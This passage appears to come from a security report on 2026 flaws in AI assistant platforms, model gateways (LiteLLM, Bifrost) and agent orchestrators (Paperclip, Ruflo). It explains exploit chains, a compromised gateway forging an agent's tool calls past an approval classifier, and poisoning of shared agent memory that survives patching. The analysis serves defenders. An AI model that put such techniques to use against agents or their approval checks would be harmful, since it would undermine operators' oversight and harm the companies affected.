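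Lilli's database probably held the more valuable material, since it contained a consulting firm's discussions and the research behind its advice. The unnamed organisation's assistant gave more access to other systems. Rehme and colleagues used a token from it to query a separate system. CodeWall found records of 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages that had passed through outside AI services, but it doesn't report logging in to any of those services.

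The two routes would also leave different evidence. Changes made with the stolen password would appear under the administrator's name, so an investigator would have to separate them from the real administrator's changes. Injected commands would appear under the application's account, if the database recorded them.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, published in April 2026, describes a third case that combined features of the first two. Pyxis, a platform that the consulting firm Bain provides to clients, sent every visitor a file containing a working username and password. After logging in, CodeWall's agent found a function that accepted database commands and ran them with read and write access to 11 databases.

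The data included 9,989 AI conversations, including some in which clients' staff asked about other companies' sales and customers. The activity log held 36,869 login tokens, each valid for a year. Any logged-in user could read the system prompt.

Another function let the intruder create accounts and modify Bain's identity directory. This was more serious than being able to read profiles, because an intruder who used this function could have kept their access after Bain replaced the leaked password. Bain replaced the password within a day of CodeWall's report and fixed the remaining flaws the day after.

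### Ordinary security or a new kind of asset?

CodeWall concluded from the Lilli case that "AI prompts are the new Crown Jewel assets". It argues that companies have spent decades protecting their code and servers, but rarely keep a history of prompt versions or control who can edit prompts. D'Angelo instead describes Lilli as an ordinary application with ordinary flaws, in which "the model became the interface to a compromised application". Rehme and colleagues also emphasize ordinary flaws. They offer to check a client's configuration and passwords first, and to move on to prompt injection once "the boring stuff" is in order.

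They mostly agree on the facts but disagree about where a security team with limited time should start. CodeWall itself calls SQL injection one of the oldest kinds of flaw. D'Angelo accepts that the stored prompts made the possible damage worse, and lists them among the things to audit, after unauthenticated endpoints, unsafe database commands and missing authorisation checks. All three companies sell security testing, so each has some interest in its own answer.

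According to *AI Security*, a later page from Security Research Labs (SRLabs), the consultancy first tests what outsiders can reach and what the assistant's identity is allowed to do, then the surrounding application, and finally the model. The intrusion at the unnamed organisation needed only the first two steps. The page calls the intrusion "One case, not a population", so it shows that such a path exists but not how common it is. CodeWall's cases aren't representative either, since its agent looked for prominent targets and the company published its successes.

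The consultancy's order is better for a team that hasn't done the basics. Requiring a login on Lilli's 22 open endpoints would have kept an anonymous outsider from reaching the messages, file names and prompts. Locking down only the prompts would have left 46.5 million messages exposed. At the unnamed organisation, switching off debug mode would have hidden the password, although an attacker might soon have guessed such a common one.

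But McKinsey was not obviously neglecting the basics. Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and Price told The Stack that neither the firm's own tools nor outside testers had found the flaw. A careful company can still overlook one endpoint, and the damage then depends on what that endpoint's database account can change. Choda recommends a separate account for editing prompts, so that a flaw in the search function can't affect them. This is a conventional precaution, and it helps protect the prompts, as CodeWall wants companies to do, so the two positions are compatible.

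A separate database account would not have protected the unnamed organisation, because the intruder had the administrator's password and the administrative interface must be able to edit the agent's settings. Protecting against that intruder would require a second person to approve changes, or an alert outside the administrator's control whenever the live settings differ from an approved copy.

It is less clear that prompts are a new kind of asset. Protecting configuration from unauthorised changes is an old concern, and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems has an entry for changes to an agent's configuration. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, agrees that the flaws in Lilli were classic ones, but he goes too far in arguing that traditional security frameworks have no category for silently changing how an assistant reasons.

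CodeWall's own work also suggests that prompts are less special than it claims. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that an intruder could have altered the pay and merger data behind the consulting firm BCG's advice to clients. That would have corrupted the advice without changing any prompt.

A careless change to program code often makes the program fail, whereas an assistant with a harmful new instruction in its prompt keeps producing fluent answers. Iwry therefore recommends that, after a breach, a company ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether the assistant's earlier answers need rechecking. In its statement, McKinsey addressed access to client data but did not say whether anyone had changed Lilli's prompts before the firm fixed the flaw.

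## Model gateways: from ordinary user to administrator to agent, February to September 2026

A model gateway is a server between a company's applications and its model providers that holds the provider keys and forwards each request. An intruder on a gateway can affect every assistant that uses it, whereas an intruder in Lilli's database could have rewritten the instructions of one company's assistant. LiteLLM, maintained by BerriAI, is one of the most popular open-source gateways. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, sees LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments.

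### What LiteLLM holds and who may change it

Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler puts LiteLLM between its assistant and the model provider. The provider key moves to the gateway, and IT gives each application and each developer a virtual key that works only at the gateway. This improves security because IT can cancel a departing developer's key without affecting anyone else, which is a good reason to use a gateway.

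But a gateway also puts a lot of sensitive data in one place. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an intruder on the gateway's machine could obtain the provider keys, the database password, credentials for MCP tools and other agents, and the text of prompts and replies. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same machine.

An ordinary LiteLLM user can send requests to models and create virtual keys for their own use. An organisation administrator manages one organisation within the gateway. A gateway administrator can use every function.

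LiteLLM checks authorisation at two points. A general check decides, mainly from the caller's role, whether the caller may use a function. The function itself should then check what the caller may do with it, such as which records and fields they may change.

### From an ordinary account to commands on the server

In February 2026 Obsidian Security's researchers found that an ordinary user could chain three flaws to become a gateway administrator and run commands on the server. They give the full chain a severity score of 9.9.

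CVE-2026-47101 involved the list of permitted functions that a virtual key can carry. The wholesaler's IT staff might use this list to limit the assistant's key to requesting model replies, so that a thief who copied the key couldn't use it to create more keys.

LiteLLM used the list in two checks. One correctly refused any function not on the list. The other, the general role check, treated the list as a second source of permission, so it allowed a request for any listed function even when the user's role did not permit it.

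Let $R$ be the set of functions that the user's role allows and $L$ the set listed on the key. A key with a list should reach only $R \cap L$, the functions in both sets. The two checks together allowed $(R \cup L) \cap L$, which equals $L$, so the user's role did not limit what the key could reach.

That mattered more because users wrote the list themselves when they created a key. LiteLLM checked that the new key belonged to the person asking for it but stored the list as submitted. An ordinary user could therefore create a key that passed the general check for every function on the gateway.

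CVE-2026-47102 was in the function for updating a user's record, which included the user's role. LiteLLM checked that users were editing their own record but not which fields they changed, so they could make themselves gateway administrators. The hypothetical intruder at the wholesaler used the same kind of flaw. An ordinary user needed a widened key to reach this function, but an organisation administrator already had legitimate access and could take over the whole gateway with this flaw alone.

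CVE-2026-40217 concerned custom guardrails, Python code that administrators upload to inspect messages passing through the gateway. The wholesaler might use one to block messages containing card numbers. LiteLLM restricted what this code could do, but the code could bypass the restrictions and run commands on the server.

The security company X41 D-Sec had independently found a way to bypass the filter on LiteLLM's function for testing guardrails. Obsidian Security found that the functions for installing guardrails had no filter.

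### "Someone earlier already checked"

Obsidian Security traces the whole chain to one repeated assumption, that "someone earlier already checked". The general check relied on the list without verifying who had written it, and the functions for updating users and installing guardrails relied on the general check. Once an ordinary user got past the general check, no later check stopped them. A developer could defend each decision, since there is little need to recheck the caller's role in a function that only administrators can reach.

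Wiz found a related mistake in LiteLLM's connection to MCP tools (CVE-2026-59822). The gateway accepts both its own virtual keys and tokens that it passes on to outside services such as GitHub. When a token failed LiteLLM's check, the code treated it as meant for an outside service and let the caller in with an empty identity, so even a meaningless token worked. LiteLLM relied on a later check that might never happen.

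The caller could then use any tools the operator had opened to all users, which might be harmless, such as a shared calendar, or might include a database. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) explains that this flaw did not make the caller an administrator, so the caller could not use it to reach the guardrail functions. Version 1.84.0 fixed the flaw.

Obsidian Security recommends that each sensitive function check the caller's role itself, even if an earlier check should already have done so. If the guardrail functions had done this, a widened key alone would not have been enough to run code. The key's holder also could not have used it to become an administrator if the update function had protected the role field.

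### Why the repair took nine weeks

Obsidian Security reported all three flaws by email on 19 February. On 24 February BerriAI restricted the guardrail functions to gateway administrators and removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where guardrails ran. From version 1.82.0 an ordinary user with a widened key had to become an administrator before running code, but the filter on guardrail code was still weak.

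The other two flaws stayed open for more than six weeks. Obsidian Security asked publicly on 26 February whether its email had arrived, and asked again on 1 April after hearing nothing. Then the fixes came quickly:

- On 9 April BerriAI stopped ordinary users from setting the list when they created or updated a key.
- On 10 April it merged checks on who could change a user's role.
- On 15 April it replaced the guardrail filter with RestrictedPython, a tool that limits what Python code can do.
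- On 22 April version 1.83.10 delivered the role checks and the new guardrail restrictions.
- On 24 April it closed the remaining ways of writing the list, and version 1.83.14 completed the repair the next day.

STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* dates the two releases about a week later, to 28 April and 2 May.

The list needed several patches because several functions could write to it. Users could create, update or replace a key, and there was a separate function for service accounts. BerriAI had to find each function and add the missing check.

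Changing the general check so that a list could only narrow a key's permissions would have dealt with all of them at once. It might also have broken keys that administrators had deliberately given extra functions, which could be why BerriAI didn't do it.

### Each patch changed the route

STAR Labs, a security research company, was studying LiteLLM at the same time for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest. The organisers settled on a scenario in which an attacker with an ordinary user's key tries to run commands on a gateway in its default configuration. BerriAI kept fixing the flaws that STAR Labs planned to use, so the researchers built four different exploit chains.

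| LiteLLM version | How the attacker gained control of the gateway | What ended the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82.3 | Overloaded the database, after which an optional setting made the gateway treat unknown callers as the administrator | The organisers ruled out the optional setting, and BerriAI repaired a flaw used to run code |
| 1.83.7 | Used a permission setting that an earlier patch had missed, then changed their own role | A check on changes to the role field |
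| 1.83.10 | Obtained an invitation in an existing administrator's name and exchanged it for that administrator's key | A session check when someone redeems an invitation |
| 1.83.14 | Made the gateway send out its own master key | A check on settings before the gateway stores them |

The attack chain against version 1.83.10 got around a good repair that stopped ordinary users from promoting themselves. STAR Labs instead used an existing administrator's identity. A team leader could invite any member of the team, whatever their role, so the researchers created a team and added the administrator to it. The function for redeeming an invitation then returned the administrator's key without requiring a login.

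By version 1.83.14, BerriAI had closed the known ways of becoming an administrator, and STAR Labs targeted the master key instead. LiteLLM lets a setting refer to a secret by name so that the secret doesn't have to appear in a configuration file. An ordinary user could put such a reference in the logging settings of their own virtual key and choose where the logs were sent. The gateway then looked up the secret and sent it to that destination.

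BerriAI had blocked such references on 13 April, but only in incoming requests. In STAR Labs' attack, the gateway stored the reference first and looked it up later, using different code. The final fix rejects the reference before the gateway stores it.

The contest had more entries than it could take, so STAR Labs did not compete. The version used at the contest lacked the last fix, and STAR Labs' attack still worked on it. An operator who installed 1.83.14 was therefore protected from Obsidian Security's chain, according to Obsidian Security, but still vulnerable to STAR Labs' attack.

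BerriAI was fixing flaws quickly by this stage. By STAR Labs' count, each of the last three chains worked for four to nine days after the release of the version it targeted. STAR Labs attributes this speed to reports from other researchers, a push to strengthen the product before the contest, and a release process that BerriAI had rebuilt after a supply-chain attack in March.

The researchers found the missed permission setting while reading an earlier patch, and they began work on the last chain by studying the patch that had blocked the previous chain. LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first, because attackers can learn how a flaw works from a public patch. STAR Labs' account supports that reasoning, but operators who rely on the public releases have to wait longer for those fixes.

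The last three chains all ended with the same LiteLLM feature, which lets gateway administrators register MCP servers that the gateway starts as programs on its own machine. An administrator can therefore in effect run code there. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a design trade-off, which the patches leave in place. Obsidian Security advises operators to treat the administrator role as access to the server itself and to limit who holds it.

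### Controlling what the agent does

When an agent's runtime receives a model's replies through a gateway, it can't distinguish tool calls the model wrote from ones that somebody on the gateway inserted. Encrypted connections don't solve this, because the gateway has to read each message to forward and log it.

Suppose an intruder controls the wholesaler's gateway. The sales clerk asks about an order, and the model's reply calls the order-lookup tool. The intruder replaces that call with a €190 refund. The runtime issues the refund with its stored credential, and no supervisor sees it because it is below the €200 limit. The intruder has not changed the system prompt, tool list or approval rules on the assistant's server. The provider's records would show the model's original, harmless reply.

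Obsidian Security demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a compromised LiteLLM gateway. When a developer typed "hello", the researchers gained a command line on the developer's machine. An automatic classifier was supposed to judge each tool call in place of the developer, but its traffic went through the same gateway, so it gave no independent protection.

Prompt injection, in Obsidian Security's words, "has to persuade a model to misbehave", whereas an intruder on the gateway can edit the reply after the model has written it. The runtime still limits the intruder to the tools the agent has, and a developer who approved each call by hand would have had a chance to spot the forged one.

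The same risk exists wherever another party carries an agent's traffic. Obsidian Security warns in particular against unknown resellers of cheap model access, who could read or alter everything their customers send.

Updating the gateway does not remove code an intruder already installed, and the administrative web page may not show all of it. Obsidian Security therefore advises operators to review the installed guardrails, check the program's files on the server, and replace any credentials the gateway may have exposed.

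### One key with two jobs

LiteLLM's master key is the gateway's administrator credential, and setting it also turns authentication on. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), in versions before 1.82.0, a gateway started without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights.

Combining the two jobs made a small mistake much worse. If an operator forgot to set an administrator password, these gateways treated everyone as an administrator, whereas the operator might have expected that nobody could log in as one. A program can avoid this by refusing to start without a key, or by keeping its administrative functions closed until it has one.

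Setting a key doesn't help if other people know it. LiteLLM's setup guide includes an example key, with a comment that operators should replace it before real use. In February, Wiz found that nearly one in ten of the public gateways it scanned accepted that key, most of them because they had no key set. Operators can change the key without updating the software.

STAR Labs points out that the master key is also more powerful than any individual administrator's account. Code running on the gateway can read the key, and anyone who has the key can run code there. An operator who suspects the key has leaked should therefore assume that someone has taken over the server.

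Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that in May, BerriAI staff accidentally published the master key for a separate platform on which the company ran agents, and didn't revoke it. In October, according to Wang, an attacker used the key to begin an intrusion that ended in a malicious LiteLLM release.

### Bifrost's management API

Bifrost, another open-source gateway, connects applications to more than 20 model providers. In September 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed two flaws in it that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Both arose because Bifrost's administrative interface, the management API, had authentication off by default.

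JFrog's *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (6 September 2026) describes CVE-2026-86242, which has a severity score of 8.1. Bifrost lets administrators add plugins. When authentication was off, anyone who could reach the management API could add a plugin from a web address, and Bifrost would download the file and load it as part of the gateway.

In Bifrost, as in LiteLLM, an administrator could register an MCP tool server that the gateway starts as a local program. With authentication off, anyone who could reach the gateway could do the same (CVE-2026-90898, score 9.8). Bifrost started the program immediately, before checking that it was a tool server.

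Attackers could use the plugin flaw to run code only on Bifrost versions built to load custom plugins. The official Docker image, a ready-made package with everything Bifrost needs to run, could not load them, so attackers could use the flaw there only to make the server fetch web addresses.

The tool-server flaw had no such limit. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) adds that the ordinary program listens only on loopback by default, while the Docker image accepts connections from other machines if the operator publishes its port. The Docker image therefore made it easier to expose operators to this flaw, although it protected them from the other one.

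Bifrost's developers fixed the plugin flaw in version 2.0.0. Bifrost now rejects requests to add a custom plugin if they got through only because authentication is off. Version 2.1.0 applies a similar rule to tool servers. Version 2.0.0 is still vulnerable to the more severe flaw, and 1.6 releases up to 1.6.11 contain neither fix.

These rules let people keep trying Bifrost without a login while blocking two of the most dangerous things a stranger could do with it. That is a reasonable compromise, but it requires the developers to identify every dangerous function. BerriAI had the same difficulty with the functions that wrote LiteLLM's list. Turning on authentication by default in Bifrost would have stopped strangers from using either of its two dangerous functions, even before anyone discovered the flaws.

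JFrog advises operators to assume any Bifrost server that ran with authentication off and its management API exposed has been compromised, and to replace its keys.

### Who answers for an unsafe default

Under LiteLLM's security policy, attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving out the master key, are "explicitly not in scope" and don't count as vulnerabilities.

There is a good case for this policy, because BerriAI doesn't run its users' servers and can't make them follow the setup guide. A vulnerability record is most useful when operators can fix the problem by installing a particular version, but an update can't set a secret key for them. If every careless installation counted as a flaw in the product, security teams would have more alerts to read and might miss the ones that an update could fix.

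LiteLLM also trusts its administrators, since someone has to be able to install guardrails and connect tools. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* gives LiteLLM's reasoning about a different flaw, which let privileged users read files on the server. LiteLLM treated it as a "defense-in-depth issue", meaning a weakness in a backup layer, because an attacker already needed privileged access to exploit it. By the same reasoning, an administrator who runs code on the gateway gains nothing new. Anyscale argued much the same about Ray.

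Wiz responds that trusting administrators makes sense only if the software limits who becomes one. If a gateway has no master key, or still uses the example value, anyone who can reach the server can exploit a flaw that officially requires administrator access. LiteLLM addressed the missing key in version 1.82.0. That change received no CVE number of its own, though the advisory for CVE-2026-59821, another flaw fixed in the same version, mentions the problem.

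Wiz and LiteLLM differ most over CVE-2026-59821, a lack of safety checks when a guardrail is installed. Wiz says the flaw lets an attacker run code with full control inside the gateway's container, the isolated package in which the program runs. LiteLLM rates its severity at 2.1 out of 10. It appears to be the same flaw that Obsidian Security included under CVE-2026-40217 and used in an attack chain that scored 9.9.

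The scores differ so much partly because they are based on different attackers. Obsidian Security's attacker starts as an ordinary user and combines several flaws. The low score, detailed in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), is for an attacker who already has high privileges. Scoring a single flaw this way is normal, but the result isn't directly comparable to a score for a whole chain.

But the low score also depends on rating the harm to the gateway's data and operation as limited. According to the advisory, the flaw could allow arbitrary code execution and expose secrets, and without a master key the gateway could treat any caller as an administrator. That makes 2.1 a poor guide for an operator who isn't sure that the master key is set, even though LiteLLM could reply that a real administrator can cause this much harm anyway. Publishing a second score for gateways without a master key would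 have been more helpful.

Acting as an administrator, Wiz used another LiteLLM feature to reach the cloud credentials of the gateway's machine. The feature has no CVE number and no fix. Wiz is closer to LiteLLM's view of this one. According to The Hacker News, Wiz says the feature is arguably working as intended, because LiteLLM trusts its administrators.

### When the vendor calls it intended

The dispute goes well beyond gateways. In *Hacking your life with AI can get you hacked*, Kennedy (2026) of the software security company Endor Labs reports 14 serious findings in seven platforms for building agents and automating work. Kestra closed two of the findings as intended behaviour, and Dify closed one. Most of the others led to a fix or to the removal of the affected feature.

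Kennedy fairly presents the vendors' argument that these products are meant to run scripts and that operators are responsible for deciding where to install them and who may use them. Kennedy thinks most of this argument is right, but that it fails when the recommended protection is missing or doesn't cover the route an attacker uses. For instance, Kestra advises operators to let only trusted people create and run workflows, but some workflows can start without that permission.

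The outcome of the case involving Apache Airflow, an older tool for scheduling data processing, depended on its documentation. Airflow's security team at first closed Kennedy's report as intended behaviour. Kennedy then showed that Airflow's documents were inconsistent about the risky practice. The beginners' guide taught it without a warning, another page advised caution, and the description in the code told developers not to do it.

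The team accepted a CVE number on that basis and corrected the documentation in version 3.2.0. It rated the flaw low, while Kennedy rates it 8.8. Workflows based on the old documentation remain vulnerable until someone checks them by hand.

Airflow's response suggests a fair test for these disputes. A vendor that makes operators responsible for a protection should at least describe it consistently and ship defaults that match the description. LiteLLM's setup guide rightly told operators to replace the example key, but if they set no key, older versions opened every administrative function to anyone. That default is hard to justify for a server that stores many credentials.

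### What trusting administrators implies for everyone else

LiteLLM's developers have also played down flaws that require an ordinary user's key. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, stressed that two high-severity flaws fixed in version 1.83.0 could not be exploited without a valid key. One of these, CVE-2026-35029, let any user change the gateway's running configuration because the function for doing so lacked an administrator check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) records that such a change could lead to code execution on the server. Version 1.83.0 fixed the flaw by requiring the administrator role.

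The distinction helps an operator decide how urgently to update, since a stranger on the internet can't use such a flaw directly. But a gateway's purpose is to issue keys, so every developer and application at the wholesaler would have one, and a thief would need to copy only the least protected key.

In *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, Palmer (2026) quotes Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, who called this flaw and a related one "familiar application security failures". Palmer also reports that Check Point, the security company whose findings prompted the article, advises testing whether the limits on restricted users are enforced.

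LiteLLM's bug bounty pays up to $1,500 for unauthenticated access to the gateway but nothing for privilege escalation by a logged-in user, which it classes as medium severity. Obsidian Security's chain is in the unpaid class. This policy is hard to reconcile with the trust placed in administrators. If administrators can run code on the server by design, a flaw that turns an ordinary user into an administrator also gives that user control of the server and every provider key on it.

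## Orchestrators and changes to memory that outlast a patch, April to August 2026

An intruder on a model gateway can alter the replies that existing agents receive. An orchestrator is a platform that creates, assigns and supervises many agents, so an intruder who controls its administrative interface can also create new agents and put them to work. In 2026 researchers disclosed flaws in two open-source orchestrators, Paperclip and Ruflo, that let a stranger run commands. Both flaws received the maximum severity score of 10. In Ruflo the stranger could also change what the agents had learned, and installing the fixed version did not reverse those changes.

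### One interface for many agents

The kitchen-equipment wholesaler began with one assistant and five tools. If it later ran twenty agents for jobs such as purchasing, stock and customer replies, nobody in IT would want to configure each one separately. An orchestrator keeps the agents' instructions, credentials and schedules in one place and passes work between them. In an emergency, an administrator can pause every agent from a single page, but anyone who gets past that page's checks can reach every agent too.

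Paperclip's developers present it as a way to run "zero-human companies". It groups agents into "companies", each with its own tasks and configuration, and one installation can host several. Paperclip's agents can connect to systems including business applications, cloud services, code repositories and databases, according to the security company Field Effect. Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, directs agents that run on the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. It can coordinate up to 100 agents on shared tasks, SecurityWeek reports, and gives them long-term memory.

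### Paperclip: from a sign-up form to a command on the server

Paperclip's agents run through adapters, which connect each agent to the place where it works. One built-in adapter is designed to run, on Paperclip's own server, whatever command the agent's configuration names. Permission to configure an agent therefore includes permission to run code, as with Langflow's workflows. In *Breaking the Paperclip*, a post for Oasis Security, Layani (2026) compares such a configuration to software deployment files, which also determine what runs and where.

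CVE-2026-41679 let strangers get that permission on servers running Paperclip in multi-user mode with the default settings. In the technical report accompanying the post, Layani traces how an attacker with no account could get from the sign-up form to the server.

Like many websites, Paperclip by default let anyone register and did not verify email addresses. A login therefore proves almost nothing about who the user is, so the platform has to treat an ordinary account as a stranger's in every later check.

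The new user could then obtain a lasting API key. To connect Paperclip's command-line program, someone creates a request that a signed-in user must approve, but the person who created the request could also approve it. Many command-line tools let people approve their own devices, which is harmless if the key grants only the rights that the operator meant that person to have. Paperclip's key granted "board-level" access, which ranks below the instance administrator who controls the whole installation but was still more than a stranger should have had. Layani argues that such a key should have required an independent decision.

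With the key, the attacker could import a company. Paperclip lets users move companies between installations as bundles of files, and a bundle can contain complete agent definitions, including the adapter each agent uses and the command it starts. Importing a new company required only board-level access, even though it had the same result as creating one directly, which only an instance administrator could do.

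The attacker still had to start the imported agent, and Paperclip checked that whoever did so belonged to the agent's company. The check worked as designed, but the attacker passed it because importing the company had made them a member. Paperclip then ran the command with the server program's permissions on the host.

The attacker never had to become an instance administrator, although SecurityWeek's *Critical Paperclip Flaw Allowed Admin Access, Code Execution* and Layani's post use the words "admin" and "administrative". An investigator who searches for unexpected administrators could therefore find nothing. An unfamiliar company, agent or API key would be better evidence.

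Paperclip's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.416.0. Importing a new company now requires an instance administrator, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. The same check covers import previews. Operators can still leave registration open, but a self-registered user can no longer use an import to run a command on the server.

GCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces the official record. The record's description gives 2026.416.0 as the fix, but its list of affected versions stops before 2026.410.0. A scanner that reads only the list could report a vulnerable server as safe, so operators should go by 2026.416.0.

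### Two routes to the same effect

Layani draws a general rule from the import flaw, that "equivalent operations must share an authorization policy". The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that $n$ functions can all produce the same effect, and that function $i$ requires a caller of rank $a_i$. The rank an attacker actually needs is

$$a_{\text{effect}} = \min(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n).$$

Paperclip required instance administrator access to create a company but only board-level access, which is lower, to import one. The stricter check on creation therefore gave no protection against somebody with board-level access who knew about importing, and making it stricter would not have helped.

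Developers can miss this because they tend to name functions after what users are doing. "Import" sounds like moving data, and Paperclip's authorisation treated it that way. Restoring a backup or copying a template can create the same agents. A reviewer is more likely to find all of these functions by asking which ones can cause the server to run a new command than by judging each one by its name.

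As with LiteLLM's guardrail functions, the check is safer in the code that carries out the action, so that it also covers functions developers add later. Paperclip's repair partly does this by using one shared check for import and its preview.

The rule has to cover commands as well as companies, because another flaw let attackers run commands without creating a company. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41208* describes how an agent's own API key allowed changes to that agent's configuration, including a field that the server later ran as a command. Someone who had obtained an agent's key could therefore run commands on the host without registering, approving a request or importing anything. Paperclip fixed this in the same release.

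Equal checks can inconvenience ordinary users, who could once import a company to try it out but now have to ask an administrator. A platform could reduce the inconvenience by letting ordinary users import only agents that don't run commands on the server. Paperclip has since moved in this direction. It keeps its most powerful adapters out of some kinds of import, checks the adapter types in a bundle, and sends imported agents for approval where a company requires it.

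### Missing checks and requests from a browser

Layani also found several functions in Paperclip's multi-user mode that had no access check. When a request arrived without a login, the server labelled the sender as nobody and passed the request on, relying on each function to refuse it, which some did not do. One returned information about an agent's work to callers outside the company if they knew the identifier of a particular run. Others revealed the instructions that Paperclip gives its agents, or the server's version and settings.

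Individually, these leaks were much less serious than the import flaw. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media that they were "worth patching, but not in the same class". But because of the underlying design, a developer could expose a function just by forgetting a line of code. If the server refused everything by default except a short list of public functions, the same mistake would break a page, and users would soon complain.

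In its default local mode, meant for a developer's own computer, Paperclip treated every loopback request as coming from an instance administrator. A hostile web page could use DNS rebinding, as in the attack on Ray, to send such requests through the developer's browser. This attack needed no password or token, unlike those on OpenClaw's control gateway. The page could then import and start an agent.

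This flaw scored 9.6, and Paperclip fixed it by checking the host name in each request. A rebound request still carries the attacker's domain name, so the server can refuse it. Layani's report lists 0.3.1 as the fixed version but elsewhere places the protection after 2026.416.0, so installing a current release is safer. Calderone also recommends requiring a login in local mode, which would protect against attacks through the browser that a host-name check doesn't cover.

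### Ruflo's default deployment

Paperclip's multi-user mode had a login but failed to limit what logged-in users could do. Ruflo's main interface had no login in the default deployment.

That interface, the MCP bridge, connects agents to Ruflo's tools. Noma Security, which found the flaw and named it RufRoot, counted 233 tools on the bridge, for running commands, working with databases, managing agents and storing memory. SecurityWeek quotes Noma calling the bridge "the single point through which every agent action flows". Its developers built it for agents, but it was also an administrative interface, because anyone who could send it requests could configure and run the platform.

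The default deployment used Docker Compose, which starts a set of containers from one configuration file. That file made the bridge and Ruflo's MongoDB database listen on every network interface. Mote points out in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that the operator's firewall still determined whether strangers on the internet could reach them. The bridge did not authenticate callers, so anyone who could reach it could make tool calls.

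One of the tools ran commands inside the bridge's container. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-59726, classifies the flaw partly as command injection, which usually means tricking a program into running a command. But this tool was built to run commands, and the missing login was the more important fault. The container limited the attacker's direct access to the host, but it also held the provider keys, in settings that programs read at startup. An attacker could copy the keys, read stored conversations, or create a group of agents to work for them at the victim's expense.

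The attacker could also write to AgentDB, the learning store where Ruflo saves patterns from earlier work so that agents can apply them to later tasks. A brief intrusion could therefore remain useful to the attacker long after they had lost access.

Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026 and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). From version 3.16.3, the services listen only on loopback by default, and an operator who opens the bridge to a network must turn on authentication.

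The developers also made changes to limit the damage from a future mistake. They turned off the command-running tool by default, required a login for the database, and restricted which websites could send requests to the bridge. The database had also been listening on the network, so securing only the bridge would have left another way to reach stored data. Automated tests now check that the old defaults don't return.

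Eli Ainhorn of Noma told SC Media that Paperclip, OpenClaw and Ruflo shared "the exact same failure", in which developer tools ship with dangerous network permissions and treat untrusted input as safe instructions. This describes Ruflo well and Paperclip's local mode fairly well, but it fits CVE-2026-41679 less closely. Moving Ruflo to loopback by default kept outsiders away from it. Paperclip's multi-user mode needed better authorisation instead, because companies deliberately open it to a network so that colleagues can use it.

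### How a false record reaches later tasks

Like the wholesaler's first assistant, the platform retrieves a subset $R(q)$ of the memory store $M$ for each query $q$ and adds it to the prompt. A false record $m$ can influence a task only when $m \in R(q)$.

Once retrieved, the record appears beside genuine ones, often with nothing to show who wrote it, and the model has little basis for rejecting it. The operator built the memory for agents to rely on, and an agent that checked every note from earlier work would be slow and irritating to use.

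The effects can spread when several agents share a memory store. At the wholesaler, one agent might book deliveries, another answer customers and a third schedule the warehouse staff. While the orchestrator's interface is open, a stranger adds one sentence to the shared memory, falsely claiming that the warehouse takes no deliveries on Thursdays. On Friday IT installs the update, which locks the stranger out.

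The following Tuesday, the booking agent searches for notes about deliveries, finds the sentence and moves six Thursday deliveries to Friday. The customer agent tells a café that its oven will arrive a day late. Because Friday is now crowded, the planning agent schedules two extra people and saves its own note: "Fridays need two more staff in the warehouse." Each agent's action is reasonable given the information it has.

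Two weeks later a manager asks why nothing arrives on Thursdays any more. IT finds the false sentence and deletes it, and deliveries return to normal. But the planning agent's note is still there, so the company keeps paying for two people it doesn't need on Fridays. A search for anything the stranger wrote would not find that note, because a genuine agent wrote it after the update, during its normal work.

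### Why the update leaves it there

A software update replaces the program but normally keeps the database, so that agents don't lose their experience with each new version. Fixing Ruflo changed who could write to $M$ from then on, but a false record already in $M$ could still be retrieved. Ruflo's new read-only file system for the container doesn't solve this either. It makes the program's files harder to alter, but the learning store must stay writable so that it can record new experience.

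The maintainers warn in their advisory, which Mote quotes, that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning". Besides updating, operators therefore have to audit the learning store, check the database for tampering and replace their provider keys. SC Media also advises rebuilding the containers from a clean image, which removes altered program files but won't clean the memory if the operator reconnects the same store.

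Replacing the language model would be no more effective, because the new model would receive the same false record in its prompt and might follow it more reliably than the old one did. A company that noticed strange answers and blamed the model could spend weeks on the wrong problem.

SC Media calls this persistence a new class of risk, though part of it is familiar. An intruder who changes a supplier's bank details in an accounting database also leaves something that no patch will correct. Paperclip's update changed the rules for later imports, so an operator who had already been attacked would still need to look for companies, agents and keys the attacker had left behind. Layani advises operators to audit existing agent configurations as well as upgrade.

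But memory is harder to clean than a table of bank details, which an accountant can check against invoices, because a learned pattern may have no outside document to compare it with. Mote points out that a system may also have summarised a malicious instruction, duplicated it or merged it into another pattern, as the planning agent did with the warehouse rule. Even after a long review, a security team may be unable to prove that it has found every affected record. Mote would then prefer a clean rebuild, but accepts that companies can't rebuild an entire system every time they doubt its memory.

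### What the researchers showed and what attackers did

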